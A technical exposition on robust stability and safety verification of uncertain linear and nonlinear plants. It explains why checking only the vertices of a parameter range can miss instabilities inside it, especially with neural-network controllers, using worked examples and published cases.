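Graph theory provides families in which the unstable plants are as well hidden as one likes. A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them, and a clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to each other. Let C be the matrix with a 1 in each position that corresponds to a linked pair and a 0 everywhere else. For non-negative weights π that add up to one, Vlassis and Jungers (2014), in *Polytopic uncertainty for linear systems*, study the discrete-time plant

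B(π) = [[0, Cπ], [πᵀ, r]],

where the upper left 0 is a block of zeros and r is a fixed number. B is affine in π, so the family is a polytope with one vertex matrix per node. If z is a non-zero eigenvalue with eigenvector (x, y), then Cπy = zx and πᵀx + ry = zy. Eliminating x gives z² − rz − πᵀCπ = 0, and the larger root stays below 1 exactly when πᵀCπ is less than 1 − r.

For a triangle, three nodes all linked to each other, the matrices are 4×4 and πᵀCπ equals 2(π₁π₂ + π₁π₃ + π₂π₃). With r = 0.4, the limit is 0.6. At a vertex, πᵀCπ is zero and the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, is 0.4. On an edge, πᵀCπ is at most 1/2 and the spectral radius is at most 0.935. At the centre, πᵀCπ is 2/3 and the spectral radius is 1.041, so the centre is unstable even though every vertex and edge is stable.

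In a general graph, the largest possible value of πᵀCπ is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the number of nodes in the largest clique. Spreading the weight evenly over that clique attains this value, and no other choice of weights exceeds it. If two unlinked nodes both carry weight, moving weight from one to the other changes πᵀCπ linearly, so in at least one direction we can move all of a node's weight without lowering the value. Repeating this step leaves weight only on a clique, where an even spread gives the largest value.

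If r lies between 1/j and 1/(j − 1), the family contains an unstable plant if and only if the graph has a clique of j nodes. Gurvits and Olshevsky use this value of the maximum. Vlassis and Jungers print half of it, which makes their choice of r wrong too. For j = 3 they would set r = 0.75, and a graph with a single link would then count as containing a triangle. Their proof works once the missing factor of two is restored.

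Deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size is NP-complete. Since a computer can write down the matrices quickly, an algorithm that decided the stability of every matrix polytope in polynomial time would also solve the clique problem in polynomial time, and so prove that P = NP. Polytope stability is therefore NP-hard. Unlike a box with many parameters, which is hard to check because it has so many vertices, the polytope for a graph with n nodes has only n vertex matrices, and checking them is easy. The difficulty is in deciding whether all the matrices between them are stable.

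The unstable part of the polytope can be very small. With ten nodes, all linked to each other, and r = 0.105, every face with nine or fewer vertices is stable. The unstable plants form a ball around the centre that occupies about one part in 60,000 of the polytope.

Gurvits and Olshevsky prove the continuous-time result differently. For each square matrix A in a family, they form the larger matrix [[0, Aᵀ], [−A, −I]], where I is the identity matrix. The larger matrix is stable exactly when A is non-singular, so finding an unstable plant in the new family is equivalent to finding a singular matrix in the original one. The squared length of the state never increases for any plant in the new family, so the identity matrix satisfies the non-strict Lyapunov inequality at every vertex. The problem is NP-hard even for families with this property.

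NP-hardness concerns how the work grows over all instances. Gurvits and Olshevsky stress that it implies nothing about a particular case, such as three 8×8 matrices. For a fixed number of vertices, known algorithms run in time polynomial in the matrix size, although the exponent grows with the number of vertices. Stability can therefore still be decided exactly for a plant with one or two uncertain parameters.

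### A plant can be stable everywhere and unsafe in the middle

Safety can fail between the vertices even when stability does not. Consider a mass m = 1 on a spring of stiffness k, with a damping coefficient of 0.1 and a force of amplitude 1 that oscillates at frequency 1:

d²x/dt² + 0.1·dx/dt + kx = cos t.

The plant is linear, and k enters its matrix affinely. If k lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the eigenvalues have a real part of −0.05 throughout the range, so they give no warning. Once the initial transient has died out, the mass oscillates with amplitude

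J(k) = 1/√((k − 1)² + 0.01).

The amplitude is 1.96 at both ends of the range but 10 at k = 1, where the spring's natural frequency matches the frequency of the force.

Suppose the mass must stay within 5 units of the centre. If it starts from rest, it stays within this limit at both vertices, even during the transient. But for stiffnesses between about 0.83 and 1.17, roughly a third of the range, the amplitude eventually exceeds the limit. At k = 1, the mass first crosses it after a little more than two cycles of the force. The vertex check gives the wrong answer because J is not convex in k.

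No common Lyapunov function exists here, because each swing would be larger than the last if the stiffness fell to 0.5 whenever the mass moved outwards and rose to 1.5 whenever it returned. A search for such a function would therefore at least not give false reassurance.

### Lyapunov functions that depend on the parameter

The previous section mentioned a remedy for constant parameters, which is to let the matrix P vary with the parameter. The simplest version for a polytope gives each vertex i its own matrix P_i. The plant with weights λ₁ to λ_N is then assigned the function xᵀP(λ)x, where P(λ) = λ₁P₁ + … + λ_N P_N.

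The vertex conditions alone do not make this work. In continuous time, the averaged A now multiplies the averaged P, and the expansion contains a mixed term for every pair of vertices:

λ_iλ_j(A_iᵀP_j + P_jA_i + A_jᵀP_i + P_iA_j).

The conditions at the vertices do not determine the sign of these terms. Requiring each bracket to have no positive eigenvalue is enough, but it adds one condition per pair of vertices. Ten parameters give 1,024 vertices and 523,776 pairs.

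A more economical method keeps A and P from multiplying each other at all. Henrion, Arzelier and Peaucelle, in *Positive Polynomial Matrices and Improved LMI Robustness Conditions*, trace it to work from the late 1990s and interpret the additional matrix that it introduces. In discrete time, one form of the condition is that

[[P_i, A_iᵀGᵀ], [GA_i, G + Gᵀ − P_i]]

be positive definite at every vertex, with a separate P_i for each vertex but the same G for all of them. Multiplying this matrix by [I, −A_iᵀ] on the left and by the transpose of that row on the right cancels G and leaves P_i − A_iᵀP_iA_i, so the condition does prove that vertex i is stable. Because G is shared, the whole block matrix is affine in A_i and P_i together. Its weighted average is therefore the same condition for the averaged plant and P(λ), and it proves that plant stable too.

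The previous section's pair of matrices, with the 2 replaced by a parameter a, shows what the new condition adds. When a lies between 0.75 and 1, every constant plant on the segment is stable, but no single quadratic Lyapunov function works for all of them. With G equal to the identity, P₁ = diag(0.5, 1.5) and P₂ = diag(1.5, 0.5), the new condition holds at both vertices for every a below 1, including that range. At a = 2 no certificate can succeed, because the midpoint is unstable.

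Setting every P_i and G equal to a single P recovers the common Lyapunov condition, so the new test accepts every family that the old one does. It is still only a sufficient condition. Its size grows polynomially with the number of vertices and state variables, so by NP-hardness it must reject some stable families unless P = NP. Polynomials of higher degree in the parameters make the test less conservative but require larger LMIs.

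The certificate also guarantees less than a common Lyapunov function does. If the parameter changes during a run, P(λ) changes with it, and V can rise even though it would fall for each fixed plant. For example, the pair with a = 0.8 passes the new test, but the state can grow when the two vertices alternate.

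## Which steps of the argument fail with a neural controller or a nonlinear plant?

A vertex check on a neural loop is still valid for a single step from a known state. Over several steps it can fail, because the state then depends on the parameters and the network responds to it nonlinearly. The argument also fails if the equilibrium moves with the parameters, if the parameters enter the plant nonlinearly, or if the Lyapunov function is not convex. Some of these problems already occur with linear plants, and the network adds others.

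### One step from a known state

Suppose that A(θ) and B(θ) are affine in θ and that the loop is in a known state x. Its next state is A(θ)x + B(θ)π(x). The controller does not depend on θ, so π(x) is the same input for every plant in the range, however complicated the network is, and the next state is affine in θ. If θ is a weighted average of the vertices, the next state is the same weighted average of the vertex plants' next states. Any convex function of the next state, such as its distance from a target, is therefore largest at a vertex.

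This can also work with a nonlinear plant. *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) studies plants of the form dx/dt = f_θ(x) + g_θ(x)u, where f and g can be nonlinear in the state but are affine in θ. With x and u fixed, dx/dt is therefore still affine in θ. Many mechanical systems with uncertain inertia, damping or friction have this form.

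The property holds for one state at a time, and a network first makes a difference when the loop can start from a set of states. A linear loop maps a box of starting states to a polytope whose vertices come from corners of the box, so for a known plant the worst starting state is at a corner. With a ReLU network, the affine rule changes between regions of the state space, so the worst starting state can lie inside the box.

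For a known linear plant in continuous time, Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, prove which points must be checked to show that the state never leaves a given polytope. The motion must not point outwards anywhere on the polytope's boundary. With a linear controller, checking this at the polytope's vertices is enough. With a ReLU controller, the network's regions cut each face into pieces, and the check must include the vertices of every piece.

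The number of regions depends on the network's shape. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* explains that in a network with one hidden layer, each neuron contributes one flat boundary between its active and inactive sides. With two state variables, 20 such boundaries divide the plane into at most 211 regions, far fewer than the roughly one million conceivable on/off patterns. In some deeper networks, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

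### From the second step on, θ is inside the network

After two steps, the state is

x(2) = A(θ)x(1) + B(θ)π(x(1)), where x(1) = A(θ)x(0) + B(θ)π(x(0)).

The parameters now appear in A, in B and in the state that enters the network. Only the last is new, because the state of a linear plant with constant θ already involves repeated multiplication by A(θ). With a linear controller, x(T) is a polynomial in θ of degree up to T.

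A polynomial can peak between the vertices. The previous section's pair of stable matrices with unstable averages is an example. From the initial state (1, 0), the first state variable after two steps is 0.25 + 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the weight on the first matrix. This value is 0.25 at both vertices and 1.25 at the midpoint.

In continuous time, the dependence on θ need not be polynomial. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a car whose turning rate p is unknown but lies between −π/2 and π/2 radians per second. The equations are linear in the state and affine in p, but their solution contains sines and cosines of p, and the reachable set is not convex. If the car drives at 1 m/s for one second, it moves sin(p)/p metres in its initial direction. This is 0.64 m at both ends of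 the range but 1 m at p = 0, where the car drives straight. A vertex check would therefore miss a collision with a wall 0.8 m ahead.

A plant with one state variable separates the network's contribution from the plant's. Let x(t+1) = θx(t) + u(t). Differentiating x(2) twice with respect to θ gives

2x(0) + π″(x(1))·x(0)².

The first term comes from the plant alone. If x(0) is positive, this term is positive, and x(2) would be convex in θ if there were no second term. The second term depends on the curvature of the network's output at x(1) and can have either sign.

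For a ReLU network, π″ is zero inside each region, and all the bending happens at the boundaries. Let x(0) = 1 and let θ lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The controller π(x) = −2·ReLU(x − 1) does nothing up to x = 1 and pushes back above it. The first input is then zero, so x(1) = θ, and

- x(2) = θ² for θ up to 1
- x(2) = θ² − 2(θ − 1) for θ above 1.

Both pieces are convex, but the whole function is not, because its slope drops from 2 to 0 at θ = 1. Doubling the controller's factor to 4 turns this bend into a peak, so x(2) is 0.25 at both ends of the range and 1 in the middle. A ReLU by itself is convex, but the minus sign in front of it makes the term concave, and a controller needs such signs to push a positive state back towards zero.

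The same structure appears in larger loops. Suppose that each neuron is either active at a given step for all θ in some part of the range, or inactive for all of them. The network then applies a single affine rule K_t x + k_t at step t, and

x(t+1) = (A(θ) + B(θ)K_t)x(t) + B(θ)k_t.

Each step multiplies the state by one more factor that is affine in θ, so x(T) is a polynomial of degree up to T on this part of the range. Where a neuron switches, x(T) changes to a different polynomial. The two polynomials agree at the switch because the network is continuous, but their slopes generally differ. The final state is therefore a continuous, piecewise polynomial function of θ. It need not be convex, either within a piece or across the joins.

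The number of pieces can grow quickly even with one parameter. In a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, the input to each neuron at step t is a polynomial of degree up to t on each piece, so it changes sign at most t times there. Each piece can therefore split into as many as tN + 1 new ones. For ten neurons, this gives upper limits of 11 pieces for x(2), 231 for x(3) and 7,161 for x(4). Real loops usually have far fewer pieces, but the engineer does not know in advance where each one begins and ends.

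Verification tools also have to handle this composition. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) describes how a tool can treat T steps as one large computation that contains T copies of the closed loop. In one of the paper's examples, a network with 64 hidden neurons steers a simple vehicle to a goal in 24 steps, so the full computation contains 24 × 64 = 1,536 ReLUs.

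A nonlinear plant can raise the degree much faster than a linear one, even without a controller. If x(t+1) = θx(t)², then x(T) contains θ to the power 2^T − 1. After ten steps the power is 1,023, compared with at most 10 for a linear plant.

Replacing ReLU with tanh removes the joins, but the problem remains. The second derivative of π(x) = −k·tanh(x) is 2k·tanh(x)(1 − tanh²(x)), which has the same sign as x and never goes below −0.77k. In the scalar loop with x(0) = 1, the plant's own term in the second derivative of x(2) is 2, so x(2) can lose convexity only if k, which sets how steep the controller is, exceeds about 2.6. Over more steps, the plant's term is no longer constant and can also become negative.

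Applying the one-step property again at each step avoids having to follow θ through many steps. Huang and colleagues mention a method for linear plants in discrete time that encloses the reachable sets of all vertex plants in one convex set at every step. This is sound, but it loses the information that θ is constant. Fabiani and Goulart (2022), in *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, instead bound the largest difference between a ReLU controller and the traditional controller it imitates. If the difference is small enough, the state ends up in a bounded set around the equilibrium, though it may not converge to the equilibrium itself.

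### A moving equilibrium changes the slope of the network

A common Lyapunov function requires all plants in the range to share an equilibrium. Talukder and Kumar assume this in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* (2021) and describe the assumption as standard in the literature. The assumption holds for x(t+1) = A(θ)x + B(θ)π(x) at x = 0 whenever π(0) = 0. But many tasks need a non-zero input to hold the target state, and the size of that input depends on θ. For example, a car needs more force to hold its speed when friction is higher.

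With a linear controller plus a constant, a moving equilibrium is a limited problem. The loop settles somewhere else, but small deviations follow the same matrix A(θ) + B(θ)K wherever the equilibrium x*(θ) lies. With a neural controller, the slope of π depends on the state, so the matrix that governs small deviations is

A(θ) + B(θ)π′(x*(θ)).

Here π′ is the matrix of the network's slopes with respect to the state variables. Even if A and B are affine in θ, this matrix usually is not. So the linearised plants inside the range are not weighted averages of those at the vertices, and they can contain network slopes that occur at no vertex.

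The earlier cruise controller shows how this can hide an instability. The car settles at 23.1 m/s at one end of the friction range, 22.7 m/s in the middle and 22.3 m/s at the other end. If the mass is 1000 kg and the controller acts once a second, each step shrinks a small deviation to between 44 and 46 per cent of its size.

A neural network could replace this controller and give the same forces near 22.3 and 23.1 m/s and exactly at 22.7 m/s, but with an output that falls steeply around 22.7 m/s and is flatter on either side. The cars at the two ends of the friction range would behave as before. For the car in the middle, each step multiplies a small deviation from 22.7 m/s by 0.95 + π′/1000, where π′ is the slope of the network's output at that speed. If the slope is steeper than −1950 newtons per m/s, this factor is below −1, so the car overshoots by more every second.

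Finding the equilibrium can itself be difficult, because training does not always place it at the target, even for a known plant. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) notes this for four of the controller types it tests, so it searches numerically for their actual equilibria and checks the eigenvalues of the linearised loop there. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021) uses the same check. It calls local stability a bare minimum and reports that achieving it took a large training set and a longer training time. When the plant is uncertain, each value of θ needs its own search.

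Aylward, Parrilo and Slotine (2008), in *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics*, point out that the equilibrium may have no formula in terms of the parameters, and then neither does the linearised plant. In an example from *Region of attraction analysis of nonlinear stochastic systems using Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (2019), a plant has one stable and one unstable equilibrium, and both move with the uncertain parameter, so trajectories settle at different points for different parameter values.

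For some plants, no controller can make the target an equilibrium at most parameter values. Dawson and colleagues train a controller to keep a car on a path whose turning rate ω is unknown. When all tracking errors are zero, the heading error still changes at the rate −ω, and neither input affects that rate directly. Zero error is therefore an equilibrium only on a straight path. Their learned certificate fails to decrease near zero error, and in simulation the car drifts away and then keeps a roughly constant tracking error.

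Aylward and colleagues measure the distance between two trajectories of the same plant, so their proof does not need to locate the equilibrium, which can move when the parameters change. If this distance shrinks everywhere under a suitable definition of length, all trajectories of that plant converge to a single equilibrium. The same definition of length often still works when the equilibrium moves. Each plant is then stable around its own equilibrium, but that equilibrium may still be too far from the target.

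### Parameters that enter nonlinearly

If θ enters the plant nonlinearly, a vertex check can miss a violation even without a controller or feedback. A ball launched over level ground with speed v at an angle α lands at a distance of v²sin(2α)/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a speed of 20 m/s and angles from 30° to 60°, the distance is 35.3 m at both vertices and 40.8 m at 45°. If the ball must land within 38 m, it meets the limit at both vertices but exceeds it at every angle between about 34° and 56°, which is 71 per cent of the range of angles.

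When a parameter enters the plant's dynamics nonlinearly, even the one-step property can fail, because the next state is no longer the corresponding average of the vertex plants' next states. Some cases are harmless, such as the car's 1/m, and Dawson and colleagues take 1/m as the parameter in several of their examples. A product of two independently varying parameters is also harmless for one step, because it is affine in each parameter when the other is fixed.

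The difficulty starts when one parameter appears in several different forms. Consider a pendulum with a 1 kg bob on a light rod of length l. If φ is its angle from the vertical, c the friction coefficient and u the motor torque, then

d²φ/dt² = −(g/l)·sin φ − (c/l²)·dφ/dt + u/l².

The length l appears as both 1/l and 1/l², and plotting one against the other gives a curve, so no pendulum strictly between the two ends is a weighted average of the end models. Suppose l lies between 0.5 m and 1 m. Then 1/l runs from 1 to 2 and 1/l² runs from 1 to 4. An equal mixture of the two end models has 1/l = 1.5 and 1/l² = 2.5, but the real pendulum with 1/l = 1.5 has 1/l² = 2.25.

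The standard remedy is to treat each coefficient as an independent parameter. Here 1/l and 1/l² fill a rectangle with four vertices, and the plant is affine in the new parameters. If one Lyapunov function decreases from every state at all four vertices, it also decreases for every real pendulum. The method is pessimistic because the rectangle contains plants that cannot exist. At one corner, the rod is 1 m long in the gravity term and half a metre long in the motor term. A controller that fails there may still work on every real pendulum, so the result is inconclusive, as it was for the impossible car in the Kharitonov example.

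A tighter polytope reduces the pessimism. The triangle with corners (1, 1), (2, 4) and (1.5, 2) also contains the whole curve but has a twelfth of the rectangle's area. Its third corner still does not correspond to a real pendulum. With either shape, a vertex check that simulates many steps still does not verify the loop, because the composition problem remains.

A larger family can also be convenient when the uncertainty is simple. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) certifies a pendulum controller whose command may have an effect up to 25 per cent stronger or weaker than in the model. Its proof replaces this uncertain gain with a larger family in which the error can take any value up to a quarter of the command at each moment. Before further training, the certified region of angles and angular velocities has an area of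 6.0 rad·rad/s, less than in a companion test of a different property. The paper attributes the smaller area to having to cover every plant in the family. Training the controller and certificate together increases the area to 8.1 rad·rad/s.

### Lyapunov functions that are not convex

In discrete time, the vertex proof also relies on V being convex. Quadratic Lyapunov functions are always convex, but learned ones may not be. For example, Dawson and colleagues define V(x) as the squared length of a network's last hidden-layer output, which makes V nonnegative but not necessarily convex.

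Ahmadi and Jungers (2018), in *SOS-Convex Lyapunov Functions and Stability of Difference Inclusions*, show with a small example what can go wrong. One vertex plant moves the state (x₁, x₂) to (x₁x₂, 0), and the other moves it to (0, x₁x₂). For both, the function

V(x) = x₁²x₂² + x₁² + x₂²

falls at every step from any non-zero state. Each vertex plant in fact reaches zero within two steps from any start. Their equal mixture moves (x₁, x₂) to (x₁x₂/2, x₁x₂/2), so the state (4, 4) goes to (8, 8), then to (32, 32), and continues to grow.

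V fails as a certificate because it is small along the axes and large between them. V is 288 at (4, 4). The vertex plants move this state to (16, 0) and (0, 16), where V is 256, so both pass the check. The mixture moves it to (8, 8), halfway between those points, where V is 4,224.

This failure cannot happen with linear plants. Ahmadi and Jungers prove that if a linear family has a common Lyapunov function V that is continuous and scales as a fixed power of the state, it also has a convex one. Their proof takes the convex hull of the set where V is at most 1. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points in the original set, and a linear plant maps a weighted average of states to the same weighted average of their next states. The hull therefore shrinks at every step, just as the original set does. This argument fails with a neural controller, because its output for an average of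 states is generally not the average of its outputs for those states.

Requiring V to be convex restores the vertex proof for nonlinear maps. In the example, the convex function x₁² + x₂² decreases for both vertex plants as long as both state variables stay between −1 and 1. Every mixture therefore settles from any start in that square, though this result does not cover (4, 4). But even for linear plants, a convex polynomial certificate can need a much higher degree than a non-convex one.

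Continuous time avoids the problem because the rate at which V changes is affine in dx/dt and so in θ. Dawson and colleagues use this to prove that their learned V, whatever its shape, needs checking only at the vertex parameter values. But the proof requires V to decrease at those vertices from each of infinitely many states, and training enforces this only at sampled states. They report small violations in a sparse part of the state space and do not claim to have verified V exhaustively.

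## What does a loop look like whose worst case lies inside the range?

In a loop whose worst case lies inside the range, the parameter usually determines which states the loop reaches, and so which part of the network controls it. The state reaches regions where the network controls well at both ends of the range, but at some value in between it reaches a region where the network reacts too strongly or pushes the wrong way.

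The three loops below are invented examples, small enough to check by hand. Each has one state variable, one parameter θ and a plant that is linear apart from a constant term. The vertex check would be valid for all three with a linear controller, so its failures here come from the network.

### One tanh neuron

The first plant is

x(t+1) = x(t) + θ + u(t), with θ between −2 and 2.

The loop could describe the water level in a tank, relative to its target. Then θ is an unknown constant inflow or leak, and u is the water that the controller adds or removes at each step. The controller is a single neuron, u = −3·tanh(x).

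At the equilibrium x* the controller cancels θ exactly, so tanh(x*) = θ/3. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², so each step multiplies a small deviation from x* by

1 − 3(1 − θ²/9) = −2 + θ²/3.

The equilibrium is stable when this factor lies between −1 and 1.

| θ | Equilibrium x* | Factor per step | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.80 | −0.67 | yes |
| −1 | −0.35 | −1.67 | no |
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 | no |
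| 1 | 0.35 | −1.67 | no |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.67 | yes |

Both vertices are stable, but the equilibrium is unstable whenever |θ| is below √3 (about 1.73), which is 87 per cent of the range.

Longer simulations at the vertices would not reveal the problem. When θ = 2, every trajectory eventually enters the interval from about 0.70 to 0.89 and stays there. Within this interval, each step reduces the distance to the equilibrium by at least 8 per cent. By symmetry, the loop also converges from every starting state when θ = −2.

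At θ = 0, a level that starts at 0.1 moves to −0.20, 0.39, −0.72, 1.13, −1.30, 1.28 and −1.29. From then on it alternates between about 1.288 and −1.288. At this amplitude 3·tanh(x) equals 2x, so the controller moves the level from x to −x at every step.

The loop fails in the middle of the range because tanh is steepest at zero. With no inflow or leak, the equilibrium is at zero, where the controller's slope is −3 and every correction overshoots. A constant inflow of 2 moves the equilibrium to 0.80, where the slope is −1.67. A linear controller u = −kx has the same slope everywhere, so the factor is 1 − k for every θ, and testing one value of θ would be enough to determine stability.

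The example does not depend on the exact value 3. With u = −k·tanh(x), the factor becomes 1 − k + θ²/k, and for every k between 2 and about 3.24, both vertices are stable while the centre is not. The loop is unstable where θ² is below k(k − 2). These values of θ form an interval centred on zero, so testing the nominal value θ = 0 as well as the vertices would expose every failure of this kind.

### Six ReLUs that also pass at the centre

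The second loop has the same plant but a wider range, with θ between −4 and 4. Its controller is gentle near the target and far away from it, but steep at distances between 1 and 2:

u = −0.5x − 2s(x), with s(x) = clip(x, −2, 2) − clip(x, −1, 1).

The function clip(x, a, b) replaces values below a with a and values above b with b. For positive x, the function s is zero up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2 and stays there, with the mirror image for negative x. Each clip takes two ReLUs, as it did for the cruise controller's voltage limit. The term −0.5x takes two more, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The network therefore has six ReLUs.

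An equilibrium requires θ = 0.5x + 2s(x). The right-hand side always increases with x, so each θ has exactly one equilibrium. The table lists the non-negative half.

| State x | Controller u | Factor per step | θ with its equilibrium here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.5x | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | −2.5x + 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| above 2 | −0.5x − 2 | 0.5 | above 3 |

For θ = −4, 0 and 4, the equilibria are −4, 0 and 4. All three lie where the controller's slope is gentle and each step halves a small deviation. A trajectory may land on a steep stretch once, but it leaves at the next step and never returns. The loop therefore converges from every starting state at both vertices and at the centre.

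When θ = 2, the equilibrium is 1.6, in the middle of the steep stretch, and each step multiplies a small deviation by −1.5. A run from x = 0 goes through 2, 1, 2.5, 1.25, 2.125 and 1.0625, and approaches a permanent oscillation between 8/7 and 16/7. The loop moves from 8/7 to −1.5 × 8/7 + 4 = 16/7, and from 16/7, which is above 2, back to 0.5 × 16/7 = 8/7.

The loop has an unstable equilibrium for every θ with an absolute value between 0.5 and 3. These values make up 62.5 per cent of the range, yet the two vertices and the nominal value all pass. Adding the nominal value to the vertex check, which was enough for the first loop, is therefore not enough for this one.

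### The two-step loop

The third example concerns safety rather than stability. In this two-step loop the plant is

x(t+1) = θx(t) + u(t), with θ between 0.2 and 0.8 and x(0) = 1,

and x must not exceed 1 during the first two steps. The controller is a network with three ReLUs,

π(x) = 5·ReLU(x − 0.3) − 10·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.7).

Its output is a triangular bump that rises from 0 at x = 0.3 to 1 at x = 0.5, falls back to 0 at x = 0.7, and is 0 everywhere else.

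Since π(1) = 0, the first step gives x(1) = θ. The second step gives x(2) = θ² + π(θ), so the bump in the network's output also appears in x(2) as θ varies over the parameter range.

| θ = x(1) | Controller output π(θ) | x(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |

At the vertices x(2) stays well below the limit of 1, but at θ = 0.5 it exceeds the limit by a quarter. On the rising side of the bump, x(2) reaches 1 where θ² + 5θ − 2.5 = 0, at about 0.458. On the falling side it returns to 1 where θ² − 5θ + 2.5 = 0, at about 0.564. The loop is unsafe between these two values, over about 18 per cent of the range.

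With a linear controller u = −kx, the state after two steps would be (θ − k)². This is convex in θ, so its largest value would lie at a vertex. The plant multiplies the state by θ twice, but in this example that would not move the worst case inside the range without the network.

In this example the worst value of θ happens to be the nominal one. If all three kinks move up by 0.1, the loop also passes at the nominal value, with x(2) equal to 0.04, 0.75 and 0.64 at θ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The worst case is then x(2) = 1.36, at θ = 0.6.

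This example depends on the short horizon. In a longer run at the vertex θ = 0.8, the state falls back into the range of the bump several times and first crosses the limit at step ten, reaching 1.06. A ten-step simulation at the vertices would therefore show that the controller is faulty, but not which parameters make it fail within two steps. This loop and its two-step requirement appear again in the section on parameter splitting.

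### Published cases

There are few published examples of a neural controller that passes at the extremes of a plant parameter but fails in between, and the closest ones all differ from the three loops in some important way.

The clearest interior failure on a realistic plant involves a hand-designed controller. In *Impulsive feedback control for dosing applications*, Medvedev, Proskurnikov and Zhusubaliyev (2023) study feedback dosing of atracurium, a muscle relaxant used during surgery. At each injection, the controller uses the measured muscle function to choose the dose and the waiting time until the next injection. Both are affine functions of the measurement, clipped at a lower and an upper limit, so each has the same form as a ReLU network with two neurons.

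The uncertain parameter α describes how quickly the drug passes through the patient's body. For the population mean, α = 0.0374, the design gives a steady regimen with one dose every 20 minutes. The eigenvalues that determine how small deviations change from one dose to the next are 0.23, 0.19 and 0.0003, all well below the stability limit of 1, so disturbances die out within a few doses.

As α rises, however, the steady regimen becomes unstable and the loop starts alternating between two states from one dose to the next. When α rises further, the motion reaches one of the clipping limits and the steady regimen becomes stable again. Medvedev and colleagues find this whole sequence for α between 0.0274 and 0.04824. The second loop goes through the same sequence as θ increases from 0 to 4. A test on the mean patient and on one with a high enough α would miss the oscillation. Varying a second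 patient parameter, which shapes the response to the drug, from 1.4 to 5.6 caused no instability.

A learned driving controller is a more ambiguous example. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, test a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. It had succeeded in 90 per cent of runs under its development conditions, on dry asphalt from a single initial state. In 1,152 simulated trials with other friction values, initial states and controller settings, 16.9 per cent met their acceptance test, which required the car to turn by 180 degrees, give or take 10, and to have stopped spinning and sliding by the end.

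Across the three friction coefficients tested, the acceptance rate was 22.6 per cent at 0.6, 4.9 per cent at 0.85 and 20.1 per cent at 0.9. Friction may not have caused the dip inside the range, because the trials at 0.85 also began with the car already rolling at 0.49 m/s. The controller failed most trials at both extremes, so it would not have passed a vertex check. It is also not a neural feedback law in the sense used here, because learning only tuned a schedule of fixed commands and the conditions for switching between them.

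Chandra Shekar and colleagues argue for starting at the vertices because physical failures tend to occur at the extremes of the parameter ranges. Their search method tests the vertices first and then probes the interior because they expect a vertex search alone to miss local extremes there.

Their data show that vertices can also mislead by missing the best case. One of the controller's settings is the reverse speed at which it starts to steer. At 10 m/s the acceptance rate was between 37.5 and 56.2 per cent, depending on another setting, while at 14 m/s and above almost every trial failed. The vertex trials use only the lowest and highest speeds, 6 and 18 m/s, so they never test 10 m/s, which works best.

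In *ModelicaGym* (2019), a learning agent balanced a pole on a cart at five ratios of cart mass to pole mass. It learned the task at four of them, keeping the pole up for about 40 steps. *ModelicaGym* proposes that the exception arose because a cart and pole of equal mass are very unstable, so the exception was probably the middle ratio. But the agent was retrained from scratch at each ratio, so the experiment shows that learning was harder there and doesn't show that a single fixed controller failed there.

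In *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search*, Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran (2019) test fixed neural controllers on a simulated one-legged hopping robot with a torso mass between 3 and 9. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons. The training method that used the least data, 30 simulated runs per iteration, produced a controller that was unstable in one region of the mass range and performed well everywhere else. A vertex check would miss such a region if it included neither end of the range. With 45 or more runs per iteration, the unstable region disappeared, so the fault may come from too little training data rather than from the task.

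### Failures at the extremes are more common

In most published tests that locate a failure, the failure is at or near an extreme of the range. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) train controllers to land a simulated spacecraft whose engine strength varies between 8 and 20, with a default of 13. Controllers trained only at the default value failed with weak engines. So did controllers trained with domain randomisation, which draws a new value at random from the range for each training run.

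In *Learning Robust Control Policies for Inverted Pose on Miniature Blimp Robots* (2026), a learned controller turns a small blimp upside down and holds it there. When a mass parameter varied between 5 and 25 grams, the controller failed only at 5 grams.

When two parameters vary, a controller can be weakest at a corner of the range. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) varies pole length from 0.2 to 2.0 and cart mass from 0.4 to 2.0 in a balancing task. The learned controllers were more robust than a classical linear one except when the pole was short and the cart was light. The suggested reason is that such a plant responds more strongly to the input than the training plant.

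Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) do test inside the range in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*. They train neural controllers for 19 simulated robot tasks with one to three uncertain parameters, then run each controller 30 times at every point on a grid of ten equally spaced values per parameter. With three parameters, the grid has 1,000 points, compared with eight vertices. In their pendulum task, controllers trained with domain randomisation performed well over most of the range but poorly for light poles, which are again at one end of the range.

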